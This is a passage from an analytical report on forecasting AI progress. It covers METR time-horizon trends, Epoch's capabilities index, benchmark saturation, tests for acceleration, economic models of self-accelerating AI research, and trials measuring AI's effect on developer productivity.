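| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | Before the correction |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | Before the correction |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | After the correction |
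| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours | After the correction |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week | New suite with longer tasks |

The correction of 3 March 2026 removed a term from the fitting procedure that had made every curve slightly too flat. This lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, which is about a third of a doubling, or roughly one month of progress at the recent pace. METR's published doubling times of 196, 131 and 89 days predate the correction. The true doubling times are probably a little longer, because the mistake had raised the results of strong models and lowered those of weak ones.

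The last row of the table comes from METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figure second-hand, citing The Information, along with a doubling time of about 3.6 months from the same source.

### Epoch AI's capabilities index

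Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, or ECI, puts models that have taken different tests on a single scale. The method assigns each AI model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*. It then searches for the values that best reproduce the known scores through

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))).

Models can be compared without all being run on the same set of benchmarks, as long as the sets overlap. For example, a 2022 model and a 2026 model can be compared through a 2024 model that shares an easy benchmark with the first and a hard one with the second. Epoch AI then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

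The ECI chart has a linear vertical axis, so a straight line means a gain of the same number of points each year. On any one benchmark, a given number of points changes the odds of success by the same factor. If a gain raises a model's success rate from 20% to 50%, a second gain of the same size would raise it to 80%. In September 2026 Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 167, compared with 125.8 for GPT-4, and put the recent trend at about 14 points a year.

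The two charts show similar rates of progress. The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, a gain of 14 points a year equals 2.8 doublings, or one about every four months. This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because both measures give heavy weight to programming tasks.

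It is also unclear whether a point on such a scale always represents the same amount of capability. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that it does not. A degree Celsius is the same difference in temperature anywhere on the scale, but nobody has a comparable unit of AI capability. The slope of the line therefore depends partly on how the designers chose their scale, and a gradual speed-up on one reasonable scale may be steady progress on another. A sharp bend at a particular date would appear on any smooth scale, but it is hard to distinguish from a gradual bend when the data are noisy.

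### When models outgrow the test

A benchmark is saturated when the best models solve nearly all of its solvable problems. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) gives the example of MMLU, a set of questions on many academic subjects. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, and GPT-4 later scored 86.4%. Since about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. Leading models have scored between 88% and 93% since 2024, so MMLU can no longer be used to rank them.

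METR's measure has no maximum score, but its margin of error grows as it saturates, because estimating the task length at which a model fails half the time requires enough tasks that the model fails. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate, then about 14.5 hours, to 8 or 20. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had human timings for five of those. METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026 with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that task suite.

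Small choices in the analysis also matter near the upper limit of the task suite. METR recalculated the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 without the tasks whose text is public, and got 7 hours 11 minutes. The difference came almost entirely from a handful of machine-learning tasks on which the model did unusually well. Anthropic said it had not trained on any of the public tasks. The estimate would also have fallen, from 12 hours to 9, if Opus 4.6 had solved every task shorter than 15 minutes, because its few failures on very easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, which then reaches 50% at a longer task length.

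The critic Gary Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the task suite looks exhausted only because METR uses a 50% success threshold, and that plenty of room would remain at 80% or 95%. He is right that 50% is a low bar for a tool people must rely on. But METR explains that a 99% horizon would be harder to measure because it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

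Adding longer tasks is the obvious remedy, but timing people on them is expensive. METR pays its testers at least $50 an hour, so one timing of a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost over a million dollars. METR added longer tasks in November 2026, but if models' time horizons double every four months, those tasks will soon be too short as well.

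### From 12 hours to a working month

The forecast date for a milestone depends heavily on which years the forecaster uses to fit the trend line. For example, the 50% horizon would have to grow from Opus 4.6's 12 hours by a factor of 13.9, or 3.8 doublings, to reach a working month of 167 hours.

| Line fitted to models since | Doubling time | Time to reach 167 hours | Date reached | Forecast for September 2026 |
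|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 24 months | February 2028 | 25 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 16 months | June 2027 | 37 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 11 months | January 2027 | 62 hours |

All three doubling times come from METR, and the calculations start from the release of Opus 4.6 in February 2026. A long window averages out noise but includes years in which companies trained models differently. A short window is more up to date but contains fewer models, so each has more influence on the result. Forecasters can therefore favor an early date by using only the data since 2024, or a late one by using the whole series, without making an arithmetic mistake.

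The last column allows a rough check. The reported horizon of GPT-6 Astra, about 40 hours or one working week, is closest to the forecast from the 2023 window. This single match does not show that the 2023 window is the right one. The new figure comes from a different suite of tasks, and the starting value was so uncertain that all three forecasts lie within its margin of error.

The example assumes that the doubling time stays constant, that Opus 4.6 started with a horizon of 12 hours, and that a 50% success rate is enough. If its true horizon was 5 hours, the fastest trend reaches a working month in 15 months instead of 11. If it was 66 hours, the same trend takes four months. Requiring 80% success makes a larger difference. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of roughly one hour, which is 7.4 doublings short of a working month. Those doublings take nearly two years at 89 days each and four years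 at 196. The example also assumes that 167-hour tasks resemble longer versions of the ones METR has tested, which cannot be checked with the existing data.

### Testing for a change of pace

A claim that progress has sped up requires evidence that a line with a bend fits the data better than a straight one. The usual method is to fit a straight line, then fit two joined lines with the bend at each possible date, and compare the errors. The bent line always fits at least as well, even if the data are random, and trying many dates makes a lucky fit more likely. The analyst therefore simulates many datasets from a trend without a bend and checks how often the same search finds an improvement as large as the one in the real data.

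Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reported such a bend. The best ECI score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year instead of 8. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an acceleration in three of the measures it examined, but not in WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems that models solve without external tools. WeirdML V2 had only about a year of data from before reasoning models arrived, which is too little for a strong test.

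The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers. Companies can therefore train models directly for such tasks with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up in other kinds of work. A new training method is also enough to explain the acceleration without any research automation, so the finding is weak evidence for the loop in which AI speeds up AI research. It does show that capability trends can change. A forecast made in April 2024 by extending the earlier trend would have been about 17 points too low by September 2026, which is roughly a tenfold error in the time horizon by Naam's rule of thumb.

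The trend may slow again as training changes. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the January 2026 figures, estimates that recent growth is about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning will already use a sizable share of the companies' computing power, so that its use of computing power cannot grow as quickly.

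Recent accelerations are much harder to detect. Suppose the doubling time fell from four months to three. After six months, the horizon would be only 1.4 times as long as on the old trend. After a year it would be twice as long, which is still about the size of the error on a single METR estimate. Tests for such changes were weak in Hendry's simulated economies, and they are therefore likely to be weak here too. Failing to find a bend in the last few months is only weak evidence that there isn't one.

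Measured trends also depend on which models and tasks are included. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models for Time Horizon 1.1. With that smaller set and the revised tasks, the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, although no new model had come out. The argument over Mythos Preview in spring 2026 also depended on what it was compared with. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, noted that the model seemed to deliver six months of progress in two on Anthropic's version of the index, the AECI. Outside estimates put it on trend on Epoch's scale. Anthropic's earlier models had lagged behind its rivals' models, so part of the jump may have been catching up.

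Todd thought the most likely explanations were a fluke or an unusually large training run, and did not think AI had made Anthropic's researchers productive enough to account for it. He also used the AECI to predict an 80% time horizon of about 6 hours for Mythos Preview. The METR chart that Naam reproduces shows about 4 hours, a third lower than he predicted. That error is reasonable for a prediction from one measure to another, but large enough to hide several months of progress. A longer record has since strengthened the case for an acceleration at Anthropic. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reports METR's estimate that the AECI rose about twice as fast after October 2025 as in the year before.

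### Benchmark tasks and real research work

Even a perfect forecast of the time horizon would apply only to METR's tasks, which are self-contained and have clear instructions and results that software can score. METR rates the "messiness" of tasks on a scale of 0 to 16. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, the longer tasks in the original study averaged 3.2, and none scored above 8. Writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. The study's extrapolation that AI systems would automate many software tasks that take people a month within five years applied only if the results carried over to real software work.

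Nathan Witkin concludes in *Against the METR graph* that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He criticises its artificial tasks and its small, unrepresentative group of human testers. METR says its timings are probably too long, because its testers know less about a task than someone who does similar work every day. If the timings were all too long by the same factor, every horizon would be too long but the doubling time would be correct. The doubling time would be wrong only if the factor changed with the length of the task, which could well happen because familiarity with a project probably saves a larger share of the time on a month's work than on an hour's.

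METR does not claim that an AI with an eight-hour horizon could do a professional's daily work. The AI agents it tested did worse on messier tasks, and they scored substantially lower when people judged the work as a whole than when automatic tests scored it. METR's *Notes* describe one such comparison, in which software project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed a popular benchmark's tests.

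Naam has taken this criticism furthest by comparing METR's trend with data from inside two AI companies. He calculates that AI systems succeed 80% of the time on real research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The 16-minute estimate is higher than OpenAI's own figure because he adjusted for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. The 80% horizons he infers from ECI scores are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. He also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's figure rose far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the METR trend implies.

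Part of the gap comes from different units. Naam acknowledges that an expert who knows the project may finish a task up to ten times as fast as METR's testers, which would reduce a factor of 33 to about 3. His benchmark figures are also extrapolations from the ECI, because METR had not measured the same models on the same work.

Whether the gap is widening depends on the success rate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October, its agents' estimated success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting a curve of METR's form through these figures, with each group of tasks at the middle of its range, gives the following rough horizons:

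| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6 times |
| 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

A doubling time of 3.6 months implies 3.9-fold growth over the same seven months. By this estimate, OpenAI's agents fell behind METR's trend at both success rates, but only slightly at 50%. They became much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. The calculation is not conclusive, because each curve has only two points and the 80% horizon is far below the shortest tasks in the data. OpenAI's researchers may also have started giving their agents harder work as the agents improved. Still, the figures support Naam's claim that the gap is widening, though his choice of an 80% success rate seems to make it look more dramatic.

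The results also differ by type of work. OpenAI found that its agents succeeded in 79% of tasks for monitoring training runs, 35% of tasks for launching them, and 25% of tasks for writing code for the systems that serve its models, so no single time horizon can describe all three.

METR's November 2026 update included tasks that call for more judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers then scored. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the researchers found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor welcomed the move towards more creative evaluations and was not surprised by the results. A success rate of zero, the opposite problem to saturation, gives no trend to extend. The models may be close to designing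 a useful evaluation or far from it.

### What a trend line can support

The trend can support a short-range forecast of the quantity it measures. From a horizon of 40 hours in September 2026, METR's three doubling times give a range of 76 to 167 hours for March 2027. Errors in the starting value and the usual scatter between models widen that range, but the forecast is still useful, and it can be checked if METR's tasks are long enough. Over several years, the range becomes very wide, and companies become more likely to change how they train models again.

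A forecast of research automation also needs a link between the time horizon and the share of research that AI systems do. Researchers could test for one by measuring both in a series of models, estimating how the share rises with the horizon, and predicting the share for models left out of the estimate. Nobody has published such a test. OpenAI's data come closest, but the relation between benchmark results and real work in those data seems to have changed within seven months. Until someone finds a link that holds for new models, a horizon of one working month should raise a forecaster's probability of research automation only modestly, however precisely the trend predicted when models would reach that horizon.

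## Economic models of self-accelerating research

No trend line contains data from a period in which AI systems did most AI research. Economists try to address this by estimating how effort turned into progress when people did the work, then calculating what would follow if AI systems supplied the effort. The method allows the workforce to change but assumes that the relation between effort and progress stays the same. This is a weaker assumption than extrapolating a trend requires, but it is still open to Lucas's critique that a relation estimated under one set of conditions may not hold under another.

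### The feedback loop

In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work could also design better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) explains why it might not. New ideas may become harder to find, or the loop of machines designing better machines may run into a bottleneck.

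Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, consider AI systems that can do every part of AI research on a fixed stock of chips. If these systems find a way to halve the computing power that one automated researcher needs, the same chips can run twice as many researchers to look for the next improvement. That improvement is harder to find because the easy ones are gone. Progress speeds up if the number of researchers grows faster than the difficulty of finding improvements.

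In symbols, let *A* be the efficiency of AI software and *R* the total research effort spent on it so far. The returns to research, *r*, are the number of times *A* doubles for each doubling of *R*, so

*A* is proportional to *R*^*r*.

To double *A*, researchers must multiply *R* by 2^(1/*r*), and each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much effort as the one before. But each doubling of *A* also doubles the workforce. Dividing the extra effort by the extra workers gives

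time for the next doubling = 2^(1/*r* − 1) × time for the last.

At *r* = 1.5, each doubling of efficiency takes 1.59 times the effort of the last, but twice as many researchers are working on it, so it takes 0.79 times as long. If the first doubling takes six months, the second takes 4.8 and the third 3.8. Infinitely many doublings would take only 29 months in total, so efficiency in the idealised model becomes infinite by then. Real software would reach physical limits first, and *r* would fall below 1 as it approached them.

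At *r* = 0.7, each doubling takes 2.69 times the effort of the one before and 1.35 times as long. The tenth doubling takes more than seven years. Progress keeps slowing even though AI systems do all the research in this case too. The boundary is *r* = 1, where every doubling takes equally long.

The value of *r* determines whether the pace of progress keeps rising, but not how fast it is at the start. Eth and Davidson expect a jump when full automation arrives, because companies could run far more automated researchers than they employ people. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate the size of that workforce in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day, and AI models used about 500,000 tokens per research task of up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI could run 20 million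 researcher-days of work every day. Allowing for a tenfold error either way, the range is 2 million to 200 million, provided that expert-level systems cost no more to run than today's. Even if *r* is below 1, a workforce of that size could bring a burst of fast progress before the pace slowed.

### Estimates of r

If software and research effort both grow at steady rates, *r* is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. Eth and Davidson compared the pace of software progress in several areas of machine learning and computer science with the growth in the number of researchers. Software had probably grown faster, which would put *r* above 1.

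Chan and colleagues rely on later estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for three subfields of AI, with central values from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21, so only the third excludes values below 1.

Chan and colleagues calculate from these estimates that full automation would make AI progress ten times as fast within about a year and a half. They express the returns as *r* = λ/β, where λ describes how the flow of discoveries rises with the number of researchers working at once, and β describes how quickly ideas become harder to find. Averaged over the three subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(β − λ), or 76%, as long as the one before. Starting from today's doubling time of about 4.5 months, nine doublings take 17 months, after which progress is more than ten times as fast.

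A λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high, since it means that twice as many researchers make 2.6 times as many discoveries. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) notes that the standard growth model caps λ at 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work. Chan and colleagues themselves list such duplication as a source of friction. The formula for *r* above assumes that λ is exactly 1. With that value and the same *r*, each doubling takes 82% as long as the last, and the tenfold pace arrives after about 23 months instead of 17. The conclusion still holds, but the timing shifts by about six months depending on λ, which nobody has measured well.

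The estimates of *r* may also be wrong in either direction. They come from years in which computing power was growing fast, and some improvements, such as the transformer design used in today's language models, help much more in large training runs than in small ones. Part of the progress credited to researchers may therefore be due to the growth in computing power, and *r* would be lower on a fixed stock of chips. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and including them would raise *r*. Ho and Whitfill counted researchers by the names on published papers, so the result depends on how they defined each field.

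Cunningham and colleagues use a cruder method and get a lower figure. They assume that software efficiency and research effort both grow threefold a year, which makes *r* exactly 1. But the estimates of software progress they collect also include 2.5-fold a year for initial training at the largest scale and tenfold a year for the whole development process. With the same growth in effort, those estimates imply *r* values of 0.83 and 2.1.

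The two papers also define effort differently. Cunningham and colleagues count people and computing power, while Chan and colleagues count only people, which they note should give a lower *r*. Their estimate is still higher, so the errors in the estimates are probably larger than the distance between either estimate and 1.

### Computing power for experiments

Researchers test ideas by training models, so a company with a million automated researchers and a fixed number of chips may not be able to test all their ideas. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If researchers become 1% cheaper relative to computing power, a cost-minimising company will raise its ratio of researchers to computing power by σ%. At σ = 0, the two work only in fixed proportions, like drivers and lorries.

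A standard formula shows the consequences. Suppose researchers (*L*) and computing power (*E*) start out equally important, and

effort = (½*L*^ρ + ½*E*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

At σ = 1 this becomes the square root of *L* × *E*. The table shows how much research effort rises when the number of researchers grows and computing power does not.

| σ | 100 times the researchers | 10,000 times the researchers |
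|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 times the effort | 2.00 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 2 | 30 times | 2,550 times |

When σ is below 1, adding researchers can raise effort only up to a ceiling, which here is a doubling. The acceleration must therefore end whatever the value of *r*.

Fixed computing power can stop the acceleration even at σ = 1. If *r* is 1.5 when all inputs grow together, doubling the number of researchers alone raises effort only 1.41 times, while the next doubling of efficiency needs 1.59 times as much effort. Each doubling of efficiency therefore takes 12% longer than the last. An *r* estimated from years when the numbers of researchers and chips both grew may not apply to a loop in which only the number of researchers grows.

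More efficient software could loosen the constraint by reducing the compute each experiment needs, but this depends on how large experiments have to be. If small training runs reliably predict what will work in large ones, efficiency gains allow more useful experiments. If a useful experiment must be a fixed fraction of the size of the largest training run, efficiency gains increase the size of both, and the number of useful experiments stays the same. Chan and colleagues think the limited data suggest that, in the second case, software alone could not produce an explosion. They don't know which case is correct. Researchers already extrapolate from very small runs, and more research might improve the method.

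Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ from changes in the relative prices of labour and computing power. Both also co-wrote Cunningham's paper, which describes their findings as inconclusive. A company could learn much more by giving its teams randomly chosen amounts of each input. A cheap substitute would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

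### Training time

The formula for *r* allows doubling times to shrink towards zero. At the tenfold pace that Chan and colleagues project, software efficiency would double every two weeks, but a leading model's training run can take three months or more. A three-month run would span between six and seven doublings, so either training runs would become much shorter, or companies would improve models without retraining them, or each new generation would be about a hundred times as efficient as the one before.

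Eth and Davidson suggest that better algorithms would shorten training runs. But a company that doubles its training efficiency can use that gain either to train an equally capable model in half the time or to train a more capable one in the same time. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that there is no direct evidence on how much the workarounds help.

Ord's analysis centres on this delay, the time needed to go once round the loop, which he calls the generation time. He points out that the usual equations treat it as zero, since they let every improvement feed back at once. If each trip takes at least a month, only finitely many fit into any finite period, so capability can't become infinite by a fixed date, however large each gain is. Ord proves that a vertical asymptote requires gains that add up without limit and generation times that shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. Generation times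 of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to 1, but times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on shrink too slowly to have a finite sum.

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can approach zero, which is a strong objection to models in which growth becomes infinite. But if generation times fell only to one month and each generation doubled efficiency, software would still improve 4,096-fold a year, compared with about sixfold at a doubling time of 4.5 months. His argument is therefore only a weak objection to forecasts of years of progress in months.

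His mathematics also affects how to read the data. If monthly growth in some measure of intelligence rose from 10% to 20% to 30%, and went on rising by ten points a month, the curve would never reach a vertical asymptote. An observer who knew only the simple equations would conclude from those three figures that it was heading for one.

### Tasks that resist automation

Work that only people can do limits the loop just as scarce computing power does. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) between automated and human tasks is below 1, speeding up the automated tasks yields less and less. Chan and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Davidson and others that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could still produce explosive growth. Nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard to automate, or on how much those tasks would slow the rest.

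Partial automation can also produce what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI systems can improve only one of them. Making that process a thousand times as efficient would cut the total computing power needed by almost half, and further gains would save almost nothing more. Progress would accelerate early in the spurt, so researchers who measured the feedback loop then might find that it sustained itself, but find a year later that it had stalled.

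The loop may also improve some abilities and not others. AI could become good enough at work that a computer can check, such as making code run faster, to keep algorithmic research accelerating without getting much better at work where success is hard to judge. The acceleration claim would then be true of benchmarks and algorithms, but change in the wider economy, and with it much of the institutional claim, would still depend on a different kind of progress.

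### The strength of the loop today

The models so far begin with full automation. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop already sustains itself with people still in it, meaning that AI capabilities would go on accelerating without more staff or chips. Their condition multiplies the links of the loop:

*r* × (research effort added per ECI point) × (ECI points added by better software) > 1.

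The last factor comes from the past relationship between computing power and scores on Epoch's capabilities index. Multiplying training efficiency by 2.7, the base of natural logarithms, adds about 6.5 points to the score. With *r* = 1, the loop sustains itself if each additional point makes research at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, more productive.

To compare this threshold with experience, they used the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. In early 2025 it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster, but in 2026 Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold uplift. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9% per point, which makes the product of the three factors a little under 0.6. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold uplift.

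That result is uncertain. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year, which is the highest estimate, *r* is 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7%, so the estimated 9% would already exceed it. But the 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues consider the reported fourfold uplift very likely an overestimate, and it applies only to human labour, which is only part of the cost of research. If labour is a third of that cost and σ is 1, a fourfold uplift adds about 3% per point, which leaves the loop at a fifth of the strength it needs. The average over 16 points may also hide a recent rise, since the latest models seem to help researchers much more than earlier ones did.

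In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, a guest essay of September 2026, Naam concludes that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, which puts its strength between 0.1 and 0.2 in Cunningham's terms. The labour-share calculation starts from Cunningham's data and reaches the edge of that range, so his result and Cunningham's are closer than they first appear. Both put the loop below the threshold, but they differ on how much research effort today's AI adds. The highest figure for that comes from self-reports by AI company staff.

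Naam also argues that diminishing returns will make each further gain harder to achieve. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, published in November, summarises a similar argument by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who estimate that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. But diminishing returns prevent self-acceleration only if they outweigh the growth of the workforce. The average estimates that Chan and colleagues use already account for ideas becoming harder to find, with β at 1.01, and still give an *r* above 1. Naam saw no sign that progress was speeding up, but he wrote before METR found an acceleration at Anthropic.

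Acceleration is still possible if the software loop is weak, because AI also earns money. Better models bring in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips to train better models. Cunningham and colleagues show that the strengths of such loops add up, so several together can pass a threshold that none passes alone. They expect the economic loops to be slower but don't quantify them.

### Where the models disagree

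Chan's and Cunningham's papers evaluate the loop at different stages, which is why their results seem to conflict. In Chan's paper, AI systems already do all the research, so the whole workforce doubles whenever software does. In Cunningham's, people still do much of the research, so better software adds correspondingly less. A loop that is too weak today can become strong enough later, and Chan and colleagues cite Cunningham's calculation as a sign that the threshold is getting closer.

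Chan and Naam disagree about that prediction. Naam treats a loop five to ten times too weak as evidence against a sudden explosion any time soon, while Chan and colleagues expect the loop to strengthen as AI takes on more of the work. Resolving the disagreement requires knowing how quickly research effort per point of capability is rising, which cannot be determined from a single average over more than a year.

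Ord disagrees with Chan about whether rounds of improvement can keep getting shorter, and with Cunningham and Naam about measurement. Cunningham and colleagues recommend tracking the strength of the loop and extrapolating to the date when it might cross 1. Ord replies that whether growth runs to an asymptote depends on the whole future course of the relation, so measuring a short stretch can neither confirm nor exclude it. He would still count a value above 1 as limited evidence for it. The growth spurts in Cunningham's paper are a good reason to agree with him. For a forecast of the next two years, however, the local strength of the loop is what a forecaster needs, whatever happens in the limit.

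These works are not independent of one another. Chan's paper has 22 authors, including Eth and Davidson, and takes its values of *r* from Ho and Whitfill. Whitfill is also one of Cunningham's co-authors. Some of the 22 work at OpenAI or Anthropic, so they know the subject and have a stake in it.

### How much confidence a model can carry

A model supports conditional conclusions, such as "if AI systems do all the research, *r* stays above 1, and chips and training time don't hold them back, progress will keep accelerating". Suppose AI systems already do all the research. If we treat the widest of Ho and Whitfill's intervals as a bell curve, the chance that *r* is above 1 is about 78%. Suppose also, with numbers made up for illustration, that there is a 50% chance that computing power for experiments isn't a binding limit and a 60% chance that training time isn't. If these three conditions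 are independent, the chance that all of them hold is 23%. The chance is higher if they tend to hold together, but it can't exceed 50%, the probability of the least likely condition.

The models do identify what to measure, and AI companies could supply most of it:

- how fast software efficiency has grown since 2024, which requires figures for the computing power used to train recent models
- how research spending divides between people, experiments and running AI researchers
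- how much research effort each gain in capability adds, ideally from randomised trials
- how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power
- how long each round of improvement takes, for initial training and for later reinforcement learning

Outsiders have almost no data on some of these. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on what companies spend running AI systems for research, though OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

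The same arithmetic applies to sceptics. Someone who is 95% sure that full automation would not lead to sustained acceleration must believe there is only a 5% chance that either all the conditions hold or acceleration is sustained by another route, such as buying more chips. The evidence on substitution and training time is much too limited to justify that estimate.

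## Experiments and field studies of AI in research work

The economic models require an estimate of how much research effort AI adds, which can't be read from a trend in output alone. If a team produces twice as much code in 2026 as in 2025, AI may be the reason, or the team may have moved to an easier project. To find the effect of AI, researchers must compare the team's output with what it would have produced in the same months without AI. They can't observe what would have happened without AI, so they estimate it from a comparison group. In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign tasks to be done with or without AI. With enough tasks, the two groups contain a similar mix of easy and hard ones, so any large difference in speed is probably due to AI. In field studies, researchers instead compare people before and after they adopt AI, or adopters with non-adopters, and have to correct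 for the reasons people adopted it when they did.

### METR's 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known trial, run by METR. Sixteen programmers completed 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI tools. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

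The tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The programmers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after finishing they still believed it had saved them 20%.

The slowdown result is now out of date, because it applied to early-2025 models and to people who knew their code so well that they needed little help. The gap between measured and believed speed matters more today, because much of the later evidence consists of people's own estimates. The trial shows that months of direct experience may fail to correct a 39-point overestimate, though one trial can't show that such estimates are always that far off.

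In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, one participant described holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI, as well as large open-ended tasks where AI might have helped more. The participant also thought it would be a mistake to still cite the result three months later.

### The follow-up trial and the missing tasks

Developers holding back tasks became a much bigger problem in the second trial, which METR (2026) began in August 2025 and reported in February 2026. The trial had 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. AI reduced the time per task by an estimated 18% for the returning developers, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. The estimated reduction for the new recruits was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase, so both intervals include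 zero.

METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had left out some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made refusals more common.

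Leaving out even one such task can greatly lower the measured uplift. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take five hours each by hand, and AI saves 5% on each. A ninth task takes 20 hours by hand and 2 hours with AI. If the developer submits only the first eight, the measured uplift is 40 hours divided by 38, or about 1.05. With the ninth task included, it would be 60 hours divided by 40, or 1.5.

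Nobody knows how large the bias was. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimated a speedup of 20% after filling in the missing tasks and developers with values its author chose to lean high. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states that recent models cause "material acceleration" of software developers. This is plausible, but the claim rests partly on conversations with participants, and METR describes the trial as very weak evidence about the size of the effect. The refusals show that developers expected AI to save time or effort, but in the first trial the expectation that it would save time was wrong.

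Trials can also overstate how much AI speeds up work. *cyborg evals*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that engineers who have come to depend on AI work more slowly without it than they used to. In its example, a task that took a person 8 hours in 2024 now takes 20 without AI. If the same person needed 8 hours with AI, a trial would report an uplift of 2.5, although the person would be no faster than in 2024. A related proposal, *we need to get serious about uplift studies*, would have engineers repeat a set of 50 tasks with the latest coding agent whenever a new model appears, at a cost of roughly $10,000 each time. This would show how much each model improves on the one before, without asking anyone to give up AI.

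### Agents on unpublished research questions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on whole research questions rather than on programming alone, using a method they call shadow evaluation. They took the central question of a paper that its authors had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but had not yet made public. An agent worked on the question without access to the paper and wrote up its answer. The paper's authors then graded the result as if reviewing it for the conference. The agent could not have found the answer on the web or learned it in training, and the graders had already spent months on the same problem.

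They did this with two papers. One was about how the personas of language models are structured and how well people can control them. The other was about finding a way to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike the data it was built for. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of credit to use the model, and more credit to rent processors for experiments.

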